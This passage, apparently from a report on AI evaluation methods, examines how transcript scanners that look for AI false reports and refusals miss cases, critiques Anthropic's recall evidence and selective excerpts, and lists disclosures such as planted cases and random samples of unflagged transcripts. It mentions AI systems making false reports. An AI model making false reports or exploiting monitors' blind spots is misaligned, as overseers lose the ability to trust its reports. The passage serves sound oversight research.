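| Evidence about misses | Recall of 17% to 93% for single scanners, with intervals | F1 of 0.998 | Found all four known incidents again |

Mohl and colleagues disclose the most. They released their transcripts and scanner prompts, and they print excerpts showing both correct and incorrect scanner results. They also state that graders of the final test set could see the scanners' output, which could have drawn them towards the scanners' answers. Dubois and colleagues recommend hiding scanner output from raters where possible. Their report includes the complete refusal scanner, so another team could run it on different transcripts.

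Anthropic's scan covered far more, but there is little evidence about what it missed. Finding four out of four known incidents is compatible with a recall as low as 47%, since 0.47⁴ is about 0.05. Even this bound assumes the four are a random sample of serious incidents, although Anthropic already knew about them when it widened the search. An elusion test would not help much at this scale, because people would have to read about 122 million of the 472 million unflagged transcripts to show that fewer than ten serious cases remained. Planting cases would take far less work, and 50 realistic ones would give a better estimate of recall than the four known incidents do.

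Excerpts are useful only if the reader knows how the evaluator chose them. METR lowered its opinion of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing examples left out of the public report, so a selection can mislead even when every excerpt is accurate. Presenting the most serious case alongside a few chosen at random from all the confirmed cases would reduce that risk. Tools such as Transect, which link each label to its place in the log, make excerpts easier to produce.

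An outsider could judge a statement that nothing was found if the report disclosed:

- which runs the evaluation produced, and which of them the review left out
- how many transcripts the scanner read, how many it flagged and how many a person opened
- whether those people read the full record, excerpts or a summary
- the judge model, prompt and threshold, and any changes made after the first results
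- the size and result of a random sample of unflagged transcripts
- how many cases the team planted, how it made them and how many its reviewers caught
- borderline cases that the team decided not to count, with excerpts.

With these details, a report could replace "we found no false reports" with something like "We scanned 10,000 transcripts and read all 200 that the scanner flagged, plus 300 of the others at random. We found no false reports. Our readers caught 35 of the 50 we had planted." Someone reading the report could then apply the rule of three and divide by the 70% recall to estimate that up to about 140 of the 9,800 unflagged transcripts could still contain a false report. That limit rises to 175 if the transcript readers' true recall was 56%, the low end of its range.
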